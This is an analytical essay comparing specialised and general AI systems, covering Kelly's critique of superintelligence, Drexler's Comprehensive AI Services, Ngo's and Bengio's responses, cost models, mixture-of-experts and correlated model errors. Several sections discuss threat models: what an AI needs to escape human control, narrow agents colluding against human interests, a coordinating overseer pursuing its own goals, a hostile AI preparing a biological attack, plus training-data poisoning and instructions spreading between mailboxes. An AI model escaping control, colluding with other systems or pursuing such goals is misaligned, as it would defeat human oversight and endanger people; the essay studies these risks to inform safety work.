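Specialist and general systems have both practised without a human teacher on tasks that are easy to score automatically, so automatic scoring does not favour either kind. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman chess in 2017 by playing against itself, and practice with automatic scores helped the general model o3 to overtake the specialised o1-ioi. Progress on such tasks is fast, so a two-year-old comparison is not very reliable.

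The need for outside knowledge better explains which tasks suit general models. They do well on medical questions that mix several subjects with ordinary language. Chess needs no outside knowledge, and predicting tomorrow's air pressure from today's needs little, so a specialist loses little by knowing nothing else. Contest programming is a partial exception, because its problems need few facts about the world but have long written descriptions that favour a system that reads well.

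Differences in training data could also explain most of these results. Specialists lead on tasks that depend on weather records, retina photographs or millions of chess games, which make up little or none of a general model's training data. AlphaFold, which learned from an archive of protein structures, fits the same pattern. Gemini may have done well on skin photographs because the web contains far more pictures of skin than of retinas, but none of these studies tested this.

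Chess also depends on fast, exact search, which more data would not give a language model. The small solvers of ARC-AGI puzzles, however, had special training data and little need for outside knowledge, and the best general models still passed them within months.

A specialist's lead is less secure when it depends on data than when it depends on the method of calculation. The owner of a general model can buy or collect retina photographs, and MedGemma shows that a model can learn from them with little harm to its other abilities. To match Stockfish without calling an engine, a general model would have to search as efficiently as a program that only plays chess. Even if it could, most people who wanted a chess move would have no reason to pay for the larger system.

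## Whether specialised systems could take the place of a single superintelligence

Chess engines and weather models still beat every general model at their own tasks, so no single system is the best at everything today. Kelly goes further in his conclusion, thesis (c), where he expects hundreds of narrow kinds of AI and no machine that surpasses people in general. Whether he is right depends on what surpassing people in general requires, and on what many narrow systems could do together.

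### From many dimensions to no superhuman AI

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, the essay with the five heresies, calls the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover a myth. His main line of argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions.
2. No single scale therefore ranks one mind above another, and "smarter than humans" means nothing.
3. Every designer faces trade-offs, so no mind can be the best in all dimensions.
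4. No AI will therefore exceed people in all of them.
5. The superhuman AI that people expect will therefore never exist.

The studies of language models only partly support step 1, since one general factor accounts for about half or more of the differences between those models. But even if step 1 is entirely true, step 2 doesn't follow.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in "practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among the fields. This definition compares a machine with people one field at a time, so it doesn't need a common unit for measuring ability across fields.

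| Ability | Best human | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (rating) | 2,850 | 3,000 | 3,600 |
| Languages read well | 50 | 200 | 90 |
| Hard proofs found in a year | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Negotiations won out of 100 | 70 | 90 | 80 |

Machine B plays better chess and machine A is better at everything else, much as Kelly's dolphin and parrot each have their own strengths. Nobody can say how many chess points a language is worth, so nobody can rank the two machines, and "smarter than machine B" has no clear meaning. "Smarter than humans" does have a clear meaning here, because both machines beat the best human on every row and would score higher under any choice of weights.

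*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the same point with baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit, but every major-league centre fielder is far better than the blogger at all of these. The reply adds that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true, because it only has to outperform people, not think like them or be unlimited. The blogger expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another.

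A reader objected that people know what skills a centre fielder needs but may not understand intelligence as well. This is a fair point about measurement, because a machine could lead on every ability that researchers have thought to test and still lack one they have missed. Its superiority would then be hard to confirm, but the idea of superiority would still make sense.

Kelly could make the weaker claim that a machine is very unlikely to beat people in *every* dimension when there are many. Suppose a machine has a 95% chance of beating the best humans in each of 20 fields, and the chances are independent. Its chance of winning in all 20 is only 36%. But it has a 92% chance of winning in at least 18, and Bostrom requires only "practically every" field. If abilities tend to rise together, as they do in language models, the chance of winning in all 20 is higher than 36%.

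### Trade-offs at a fixed budget

Step 3 is harder to dismiss, because trade-offs are real when the budget is fixed. Imagine ten tasks that have nothing in common. A system's score on each is ten times the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so each extra unit of power helps less than the one before. The best people score 50 on every task. (The rule and the numbers are invented.)

| System | Computing power | Number of tasks | Score on each |
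|---|---|---|---|
| Small specialist | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Small generalist | 100 | 10 | 32 |
| Large specialist | 1,000 | 1 | 316 |
| Large generalist | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

At either budget, a specialist easily beats the generalist at the specialist's own task, as Kelly would expect. But the large generalist scores twice as high as the best people on all ten tasks. Step 4 conflates the comparison with specialists and the comparison with people. The trade-off limits a system relative to others with the same resources, and a machine can have far more resources than a human brain. If the tasks shared some skills, as office jobs share the need for English, the generalist would do even better.

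The example would favour Kelly if abilities levelled off near the human level, which is his fourth heresy. Some abilities do, such as playing noughts and crosses, which most adults can already do perfectly. But chess engines show that the human level can be far below the limit. His third and fifth heresies matter less here. The cost of copying human thought is no obstacle to a machine that thinks differently, and slow experiments would limit what a superintelligence could achieve but wouldn't prevent one from existing.

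Kelly is right that no single industrial machine outperforms people at every physical task, but thousands of machines together outperform people at many of them. A similar collection of thinking machines might make a single superintelligence unnecessary.

### Comprehensive AI Services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, worked this idea out in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Other writers on AI risk had usually pictured a superintelligence as an agent, a system that pursues goals in the world, and many expected it to improve its own program until it could do almost anything. Drexler instead describes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a growing collection of systems that each perform tasks for a client, either a person or another program.

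A typical service is bounded, meaning that it uses limited resources to deliver a limited result in a limited time. Drexler gives the example of a translation system, which takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. It may need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry to translate well, but it uses that knowledge only to translate. Its job is narrow but its abilities may not be, so it would not be a specialist in the full sense that Transpara is.

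The collection becomes general because some of its services build new services. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and thinks AI research can supply that ability. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can also automate the tasks in AI research, such as designing networks, writing tests and improving chips. Progress would then speed up across the field without any one system rewriting itself.

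The case for using specialised systems instead of a single superintelligence depends on separating competence from learning. Drexler points out that an expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve difficult problems. AI developers routinely separate the two when they train a system, release a fixed version, collect experience from many copies and use it to train the next version. A service can therefore be very good at its job without changing while people use it.

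A collection of specialised systems can be general even if none of its members is. Suppose three specialists score (95, 5, 5), (5, 95, 5) and (5, 5, 95) on three tasks, and a person scores 60 on each. Each specialist beats the person on only one task. But if something sends each task to the right specialist, the collection scores 95 on all three and beats the person on every task.

Drexler suggests that a computer could choose the right service for a task by describing each task and service as a list of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together, and sending each request to the nearest service. With two numbers per list, a request might be at (0.8, 0.6), a general translation service at (1, 0) and a service for medical documents at (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the request a similarity of 0.80 to the first service and 0.96 to the second, so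 the computer sends it to the medical service. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers. Drexler compares the services to tiles, and a gap between tiles shows where someone needs to develop a new service.

He sees little reason to put all of this inside one agent. No single service needs every ability, and an agent that could do everything would still have to contain the same functions, but engineers could not easily inspect or test them there. Separate systems can also check one another. One can propose a design while others, built independently, look for faults in it.

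It is less clear whether the full collection would itself be a superintelligence. Bostrom's definition allows a network of computers but excludes companies and the scientific community because, he says, they are not intellects and do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Drexler's collection would include a service that presents all the others through one seamless interface, so people could converse with it. It might look exactly like a single superintelligence to its users, but its structure would be different.

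### Designing a drug with a chain of services

Drexler outlines how a group of services could handle engineering design. The outline also fits medicine. Suppose a hospital group wants a daily pill for a kidney disease. A chain of services might work like this:

1. A conversation service asks doctors and patients what they need, such as a pill that is safe to take with common blood-pressure drugs.
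2. Another service turns the answers into a technical specification. The drug must block a certain protein, survive stomach acid and leave the heart alone.
3. A system like AlphaFold predicts the shape of the protein.
4. A generator proposes molecules that might fit it, starting with a library of earlier designs.
5. Prediction services estimate how well each molecule works and how poisonous it is. Their scores go back to the generator, which tries again.
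6. Independent critics look for problems in the best candidates.
7. A planning service proposes laboratory tests and then clinical trials. People decide which to approve, as the law requires.

Suppose the prediction services cannot estimate liver damage. A development service gathers data on known drugs, trains a new predictor, tests it on drugs left out of its training data and adds it to the fifth step. The collection gains this ability without any change to the existing services.

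Drexler argues that curing cancer is really many tasks, including laboratory work, budgeting, trials and patient care, with different people responsible for each. A service that ranks molecules can do its job without a complete definition of human welfare. Drexler is responding to a well-known worry that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, because nobody had managed to list everything it must not do.

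The chain works best when the requirements of each step are known in advance, but research is often less orderly. Suppose the trial shows that the pill does nothing for the kidneys but greatly improves patients' sleep. The right response might be to change the specification, look for a different protein or start treating another illness. Someone or something has to understand the whole project to choose between these options.

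### Tasks that do not come apart

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, who discussed Drexler's model with him several times, agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. But he doubts that the services will stay both separate and competitive, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

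His own article was an example. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Drexler's model allows a single large service to do both, since Drexler expects complex services to be neither indivisible nor split into tiny parts. However, a service that can understand a new theory and write a good criticism of it is already quite general.

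Ngo also argues that people use many of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, combining the services is likely to be more efficient, especially if the combined system can learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Even if a system has separate internal parts, he expects training to find better ways of dividing the work than engineers could specify. Drexler accepts training of this kind for individual services, but he and Ngo disagree about how much of the work one such service would eventually take on.

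Something also has to coordinate the services. Ngo thinks this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. Whether that works also depends on how much efficiency the system loses when engineers divide a task that is hard to divide.

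### Turning tools into agents

A bounded service can also become part of an agent without being changed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen to a system that only answers questions. A user writes a program that asks the system what an agent would do next to reach some goal. The program carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. This loop can continue indefinitely, even though each answer is a limited task.

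Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in 2016 that people would have strong reasons to turn AI tools into agents. An agent can act without waiting for someone to read and approve each recommendation, which gives it an advantage in markets and other competitive settings. It can also become better at thinking, because it can choose which information to collect, which experiments to run and when to use another program. A tool relies on a person for these choices. On this argument, a ban on autonomous action would make a system less useful even to a user who only wants good answers.

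In a partial reply, Drexler accepts that speed favours automatic control in trading or missile defence, but thinks that quality matters more in long-term decisions. If an AI can make an excellent decision, it can also offer a list of excellent options, and a person can quickly choose one. He expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority because they have little to gain by giving it up.

Ngo is less confident. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company may see no reason to keep the executive. Separate services could then merge into one system that runs the company, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as raising its value for shareholders. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. They mainly disagree about how often organisations would choose such a system. Drexler's reply is stronger for a few important decisions a year than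 for thousands of small decisions an hour that add up to a strategy.

### What general models changed

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI presented GPT-2. Many readers concluded from the report that developers would train a separate system for each job. That would be very wasteful now that good models are so expensive to train. Developers usually adapt a base model instead, so many of the specialised systems Drexler described are now versions of a few general models.

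This weakens one of the advantages he claimed for separate services. Suppose a checker misses 20% of dangerous designs. Three independent checkers would all miss the same design 0.8% of the time. If all three come from one base model and have the same blind spot, together they may still miss nearly 20%. Fine-tuning them for different jobs does not guarantee that they make different mistakes. However, a regulator can examine a few base models more easily than thousands of unrelated systems.

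Drexler reconsidered his report about four years later. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but acknowledged that one language model could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. He conceded that such models weaken his argument that a unified system would be needlessly complicated, and that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought. But he still believed the services model fitted events quite well. People mostly use general models for particular jobs, and a general model makes it easier to produce a system for each job.

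That defence is right about how people use AI, but it means Drexler's model supports thesis (c) much less than it seemed to, because a hundred services may all run on one model.

In December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and other researchers returned to the idea that a group of systems could have general ability. They suggested that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills and tools, none general enough alone. They were mainly concerned with safety. Testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do, so they proposed controlled markets where agents would trade services under supervision, with their transactions recorded and their reputations at stake.

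The patchwork idea differs from Drexler's in emphasis. He mostly describes structures that engineers design, while a patchwork could form as different companies connect their agents. A patchwork could also become capable quite suddenly. If a project needs ten skills and the group has nine, the group may achieve nothing, but one new member with the missing skill could allow it to complete the project. Goldfeder and colleagues also favour combining specialists, but they would still have to show that the combination remains narrow.

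### Narrow systems that cannot escape control

Bengio and colleagues are instead interested in narrow systems as a way to keep AI under human control. They think an AI needs three things to escape that control: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Removing any one should prevent most of the dangers. One way to limit intelligence is to restrict what a system knows, and they note that superhuman programs for chess or protein structures are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape.

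Few leading developers take this route, because breadth is useful. According to Bengio and colleagues, systems that learn about many subjects can draw analogies between them and reason in ways that would otherwise be impossible. The same breadth can help a system with bad goals to make dangerous plans. The paper therefore suggests using a safe generalist to make safe specialists:

1. Build a general AI that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals.
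2. Choose a field that does not require expert knowledge of persuasion or hacking.
3. Have the general AI produce artificial training data for that field.
4. Train a new, narrow AI on these data.

The result could be superhuman in its field and still unable to escape control by itself. This resembles the proposals for systems that know little about people, and Mini-Enedina shows on a small scale that artificial data can produce a narrow model. But the first step is the hardest because it requires a powerful general AI that is already safe, so the plan depends on general intelligence rather than avoiding it.

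Bengio and colleagues also warn that a narrow agent might find a way to create a more capable version of itself, and that several narrow agents with complementary skills might work together against human interests. One could be good at hacking, another at persuasion and a third at managing money. They would not need instructions to cooperate if cooperating helped each reach its own goals. As with the three specialists that together beat a person at every task, the group can do more than any one member, so limits on each system do not automatically limit the group.

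Drexler thinks developers can prevent such collusion by using systems with different knowledge and roles, having them compete, and giving critics no memory of past dealings on which to build trust. He considers deceptive cooperation fragile under these conditions. This seems reasonable for a company that controls all the services it uses, but less so for agents with different owners that meet on the open internet, where no one can enforce the same precautions.

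Bengio and colleagues' preferred safeguard is an AI without goals that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action could cause harm. If the probability is too high, the system blocks the action. They say that this guard must be at least as capable as the agent it watches. Like Drexler's translator, it would have broad knowledge but be narrow in what it can do, whereas the safe specialists would be narrow in both.

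### Best at everything, decisive power and general capability

People who argue about a single superintelligence often confuse three predictions, each of which could come true without the others: that one model will be the best at everything, that one system will have decisive power, and that general capability will exist at all.

Bostrom's definition compares a superintelligence with people, so a general model could meet it while losing every chess game to Stockfish, as long as it was far better than the best humans at chess and at practically everything else. Kelly's trade-offs make it unlikely that one system would also beat every specialised system at its own task, because developers can always spend a large budget on a single task.

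Decisive power depends on much more than skill. A system that was excellent at everything but could only print answers for one careful reader might have little influence. A weaker system could have a great deal of influence if it controlled money, computers or weapons, and it could call on specialists for the skills it lacked. The number of rivals also matters, because if ten companies have about equally strong systems, none may be able to dominate the rest.

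Having many AI systems does not guarantee safety. Bengio and colleagues point out that a single hostile AI could secretly prepare a biological attack. Even with help from friendly AIs, people might need months or years to test and produce a vaccine. Drexler is more hopeful that security services built with advanced AI could restrain dangerous agents, including very intelligent ones. They disagree largely about whether defence can keep up with attack, and knowing how many dimensions intelligence has does little to settle that question.

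General capability is the least doubtful of the three. Ngo expects it to end up in unified agents, and Bengio and colleagues hope to put it into a system without goals. Drexler would spread it over many services but does not deny that it will exist. He says "comprehensive" in his model's name means in effect the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

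## What decides how many kinds of AI get built

A company that wants AI for one job can train a specialised model or adapt an existing general one. The number of kinds of AI depends largely on how many companies choose to train their own, and most companies decide based on cost.

### When a specialist pays for itself

Suppose an insurer wants a system to sort claims. Training a specialist from scratch costs $5 million, while adapting a general model costs $0.1 million. Each query then costs 0.1 cents with the specialist and 1 cent with the general model, so the specialist saves $0.009 per query. (All of these figures are invented.) The two options cost the same after

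($5,000,000 − $100,000) / $0.009 ≈ 544 million queries

An insurer with a million queries a day would reach that point in about a year and a half, while one with 10,000 a day would take about 149 years.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| None | 544 million |
| Training the specialist costs only $1 million | 100 million |
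| The general model's price falls to 0.5 cents per query | 1,225 million |
| The general model's price falls to 0.1 cents per query | never pays |
| Privacy rules add $3 million to the cost of using the general model | 211 million |
| The specialist's faster answers are worth an extra 0.5 cents each | 350 million |

Some requirements rule out the general model. If the law forbids the insurer to send claims to another company, and it cannot run the general model on its own computers, it needs the specialised model no matter how few queries it has. A car's braking system likewise can't wait for a large model to answer.

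The saving also depends on how many mistakes the specialist makes. If it makes one more mistake per 1,000 queries than the general model, and each mistake costs $5 to fix, the saving per query falls from 0.9 cents to 0.4 cents, the same drop as if the general model's price had halved.

The general model's price may also fall before the insurer gets its money back. If that price halves every year, an insurer with a million queries a day needs about 2.3 years to break even instead of 1.5. An insurer with half a million a day never breaks even, because by the fifth year the general model is cheaper to run than the specialist.

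A company can also get low running costs more cheaply by adapting a *small* general model. Suppose this costs $0.3 million, plus 0.2 cents per query. Its total cost falls below that of the adapted large model after 25 million queries, and the specialist trained from scratch becomes the cheapest option only after 4.7 billion. Companies that want narrow products therefore have good reason to build them on existing base models.

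### Small specialised models on sale

Google sells a product of this type for computer security. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a model that finds and fixes flaws in software. Google made it by fine-tuning 3.5 Flash, one of its smaller general models. The cyber model is cheap enough for Google's security program, CodeMender, to call it up to five times per report.

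Google tried it on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. With a fixed number of calls, it found 55 confirmed flaws, compared with 47 for the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger general model from Anthropic. The gain of about 17% over 3.5 Flash comes from specialising alone, while the lead over Opus also reflects other differences between the two companies' models.

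Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports similar results for a later version. On an outside test of repairing flaws, 3.8 Flash Cyber succeeded 47.2% of the time and a leading general model 47.8%. On an internal test, Google's security business Wiz found that 3.8 Flash Cyber detected more flaws than other leading models and cost 2.3 to 5.2 times less.

At those ratios, the insurer's specialist would save 0.57 to 0.81 cents per query instead of 0.9, and would need about 610 to 870 million queries to pay for itself. Flash Cyber probably needs far fewer, because Google did not train it from scratch. Google has not published the cost of the extra training, so customers cannot check the calculation.

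These figures come from Google, which sells both the specialised model and the general one. Warner and colleagues found in their medical tests that long answers can make a model expensive to run, and Google acknowledges that 3.8 Flash sometimes uses more tokens because it takes extra reasoning steps.

Google had a security reason as well as a financial one for making Flash Cyber a separate product. It offers the model only to governments and other trusted defenders, because a model that finds flaws is also useful to attackers. A company may therefore sell two versions of a model even when one would be cheaper to maintain.

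### Mixture-of-experts models

Developers have also made general models cheaper to run. One common design is the mixture of experts, in which each token uses only part of the network. In an ordinary network, every token passes through all the parameters of a layer. A mixture-of-experts layer works like this:

1. The layer contains many small networks, called experts.
2. A router, which is another small network, gives each expert a score for the current token.
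3. The token goes only to the experts with the highest scores.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

The layer's output is *y* = Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*), where *x* is the input, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ is its weight. If the router chooses two experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and they produce 10 and 20, the layer's output is 13. The other experts have a weight of zero, so the computer doesn't have to run them.

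The general model Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 6% of its experts for each token. Such a model can store as much as a large network while costing about as much to run as a small one. In the insurer's case, this would narrow the price difference between a general model and a specialist, making the specialist harder to justify.

The word "expert" suggests that one part of the network handles medicine and another handles law. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) examined hundreds of experts in three models to find out what each one does. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages on which it had the largest effect and had a language model write a one-sentence description. They then tested whether a language model could use the description to tell passages that activated the expert from passages that activated others. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where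 1 is perfect.

Most of the experts' jobs were much narrower than a school subject. One expert completed the endings of chemical names, and another closed brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. A few jobs were closer to a subject. One expert responded to patents and legal documents, another to the provinces and districts of Iran, and a third to the rules of role-playing games.

Other studies find more recognisable groups. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) labels the 128 experts in one layer and sorts them into domains such as computing, which includes experts for Java and Android programming and for web pages. A language model wrote the labels and chose the domains, so this sorting may make the groups look neater than they are. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that experts process text on several subjects but receive larger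 shares of some than of others. The experts most associated with a subject received a share of its text about 4 to 26 percentage points larger than their share of other text.

The answer also depends on the model. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares how two models handle Hebrew and English. In a Nemotron model, 94 of 128 experts were not clearly used more for one language than the other, while in a Qwen model more than half were.

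A model with thousands of these experts is still one base model. The patent expert takes in numbers that earlier layers have calculated, and later layers use its output, so it could not process a patent by itself. The router also isn't instructed to sort text by subject, whereas Roland and colleagues trained removable modules specifically for virology and Lisp.

### Three measures of variety

Anthropic sells one base model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations with identical weights, the parameter values set by training. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is for approved users. A third product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos.

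Whether Fable and Mythos are one kind of AI or two depends on the measure:

- Capability profiles show what each system can do for its users. Fable and Mythos differ in the blocked areas and are otherwise much the same.
- Errors show whether systems go wrong on the same questions and in the same way. Fable and Mythos should make nearly the same mistakes outside the blocked areas, because the same parameters produce their answers.
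- Base models show how many separately trained foundations there are. Fable and Mythos share one.

| Pair of systems | Capability profiles | Errors | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | differ where safeguards apply | probably almost the same | one |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber | differ mainly in security | probably similar | one |
| Two rival companies' general models | similar | often shared | two |
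| A chess engine and a weather model | completely different | no common task to compare | two |

A buyer looking for a tool mostly cares about profiles. Someone who wants one AI to check another needs systems that make different errors. The number of base models matters if a hidden flaw in one could affect every product built on it. Counted by profile, companies could create hundreds of kinds of AI this year without training a new base model.

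### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Separate base models would be a better safeguard if they failed on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If two models miss the same 20 questions and give the same wrong answer to 12 of them, their agreement is 60%. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

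| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them.

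Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and people choose them too. Faulty questions may also explain part of the link with accuracy, since two good models can agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong when the official answer is mistaken. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that models from different companies are independent.

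Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people randomly and independently, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of that difference is reasonable, since a badly qualified applicant should do badly at every firm. But a good applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has less chance of getting an interview elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

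Combining models may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors explain part of this, but a vote can also score below the best model because the other models are weaker.

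### Similar answers to open questions

Good models ought to agree on most exam questions because these have right answers, but a request for a poem or a slogan leaves much more room for variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured how similar the answers were using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity between different models' answers was 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

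*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures look more striking than they are. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such answers naturally have little in common. Any two advertisements for the same phone case will mention phones and design, even if the ideas behind them differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request were typically 70% to 72% similar.

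They also compared how often pairs of answers were more than 80% similar. This was true of 20% to 32% of their different-idea pairs. It was two to three times as common among the pairs in the original study, so part of the effect remains.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues found that most answers called time a river and a smaller group called it a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found many other metaphors, including a pickpocket and a glacier. But 80.5% of the answers used a river, which seems to me remarkable agreement among models from three companies.

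Neither study collected answers from people for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who did collect them and found that language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. But Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by changing the request, so part of the sameness is a shared tendency rather than a limit on what the models can produce.

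### Whether models come to represent the world alike

Models might also resemble one another internally. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before it produces an answer. In 2024, Huh and other researchers proposed that these representations grow more alike as networks get larger and more capable, even between image and text networks. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and suggested that the networks are all approaching the same statistical picture of reality. If so, separately trained base models could vary much less than their number suggests.

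One way to test this is to take 1,000 pictures with captions and choose one, such as a picture of a beach. An image model is used to find the ten other pictures it represents most similarly, and a text model is used to find the ten other captions it represents most like the beach's caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the overlap is 30%. If the two models' representations were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 10/999, or about 1%.

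Other measures compare the whole arrangement of the representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that network size can distort these measures. Larger networks produce longer lists of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated networks. They also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. This means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks, so the larger pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

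Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairs, so that the beach picture might go with a caption about a dog. They recalculated the scores many times to see how high they could get by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. The apparent convergence largely disappeared in measures that compare whole arrangements. The overlap between nearest neighbours remained, although the exact distances to those neighbours did not match. This suggests that networks are becoming more similar in which things they represent as alike, but not in how they arrange all of them.

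The correction is itself disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best match over many layers can remove the trend, so they consider wider convergence an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a different problem, because it found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, which suggests that some of the similarity comes from their common architecture. Trained models were similar mostly in how they process the input, and were most similar on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

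*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar representations would not prove that models had found one underlying reality, because the models might share patterns in their data that reveal little about the world. But the extent of the similarity matters more than its cause when counting kinds of AI, since models that have learned the same misleading pattern can still fail together.

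The similarity is mainly among models that learn from much the same material, which includes most general models. None of this evidence shows that specialists in different fields are becoming alike, because the tests need matched inputs, such as a picture and its caption, and there is no natural match between a chess position and a weather map.

### Four arguments for specialising on purpose

If the market produces too little variety, a government or company could pay for more. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) offer four arguments for specialised systems in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, drawing on machine-learning robustness, computer security, the social sciences and cultural evolution. They call a system specialised if outside users can ask it to do only a few tasks, even if it is very complex inside. A huge language model that customers can use only for translation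 would qualify, so some of their arguments support narrow products more than narrow abilities.

Large models are harder to protect from people who plant harmful examples in the training data. A common defence is to delete examples that look unusual. But when each example consists of thousands of numbers, even legitimate examples lie far from the average and from one another, so a harmful one is easier to hide. General models also need very mixed data, much of it from the web, which makes bad material harder to recognise. The more text a model accepts in one request, the more room an attacker has to get around its safeguards.

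A general model can have better defences, however, because its many users share the cost. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in seven areas and brought in outside testers, which few makers of small specialised systems could afford. The developer of a general model can also fix a fault once for all its users. But a general model needs more testing and more safeguards than a system that only reads mammograms, which doesn't have to be prevented from helping hackers. Fable's safeguards also block some harmless requests as a precaution.

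El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning from many subjects together has a statistical advantage. According to a result called Stein's paradox, when estimating three or more unrelated averages, adjusting the estimates together can reduce the total expected error. But the researchers argue that joint learning takes more computing power and lets false data about one subject affect the others.

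**Computer security.** Engineers usually build complicated software from modules, each with one clearly defined job. They can test a module separately, replace it if it fails and give it only the access it needs. A program that sorts photographs doesn't need access to the internet or the keyboard, and without that access, an attacker who takes over the program can do less damage. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point to SHA-256, a widely used function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Because SHA-256 does only one thing, experts have been able to study it thoroughly for years.

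A company can limit a general model's access in the same way, and a single system has fewer connections that can fail. Modules offer little protection if one acts on another's output without enough checking. For example, a language model that sends emails without a check can spread malicious instructions from one mailbox to the next. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also admit that tasks such as translation and drafting emails are very difficult to define precisely, which makes it hard to build well-tested modules for them.

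One argument for specialised AI comes from economics. Adam Smith described a pin factory that produced far more by dividing the work into eighteen operations. David Ricardo showed that a less productive country can still gain from trade by concentrating on what it does relatively well. Suppose a general system can check 10 contracts or translate 20 letters in an hour, while a small one can check 1 contract or translate 10 letters. The general system is better at both tasks. But in the time each takes to check one contract, the general system could translate only two letters, while the small one could translate ten, so the general system should check contracts and leave the letters to the small one.

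Ricardo's argument works for countries because a country can't copy its workers, but a company can copy a general model whenever it has enough chips. If a general model and a small one run on the same chips, and the general model does more of each job per chip, nobody needs the small one. Smith himself noticed that dividing the work pays only if the market is large enough, which for the insurer means 544 million queries.

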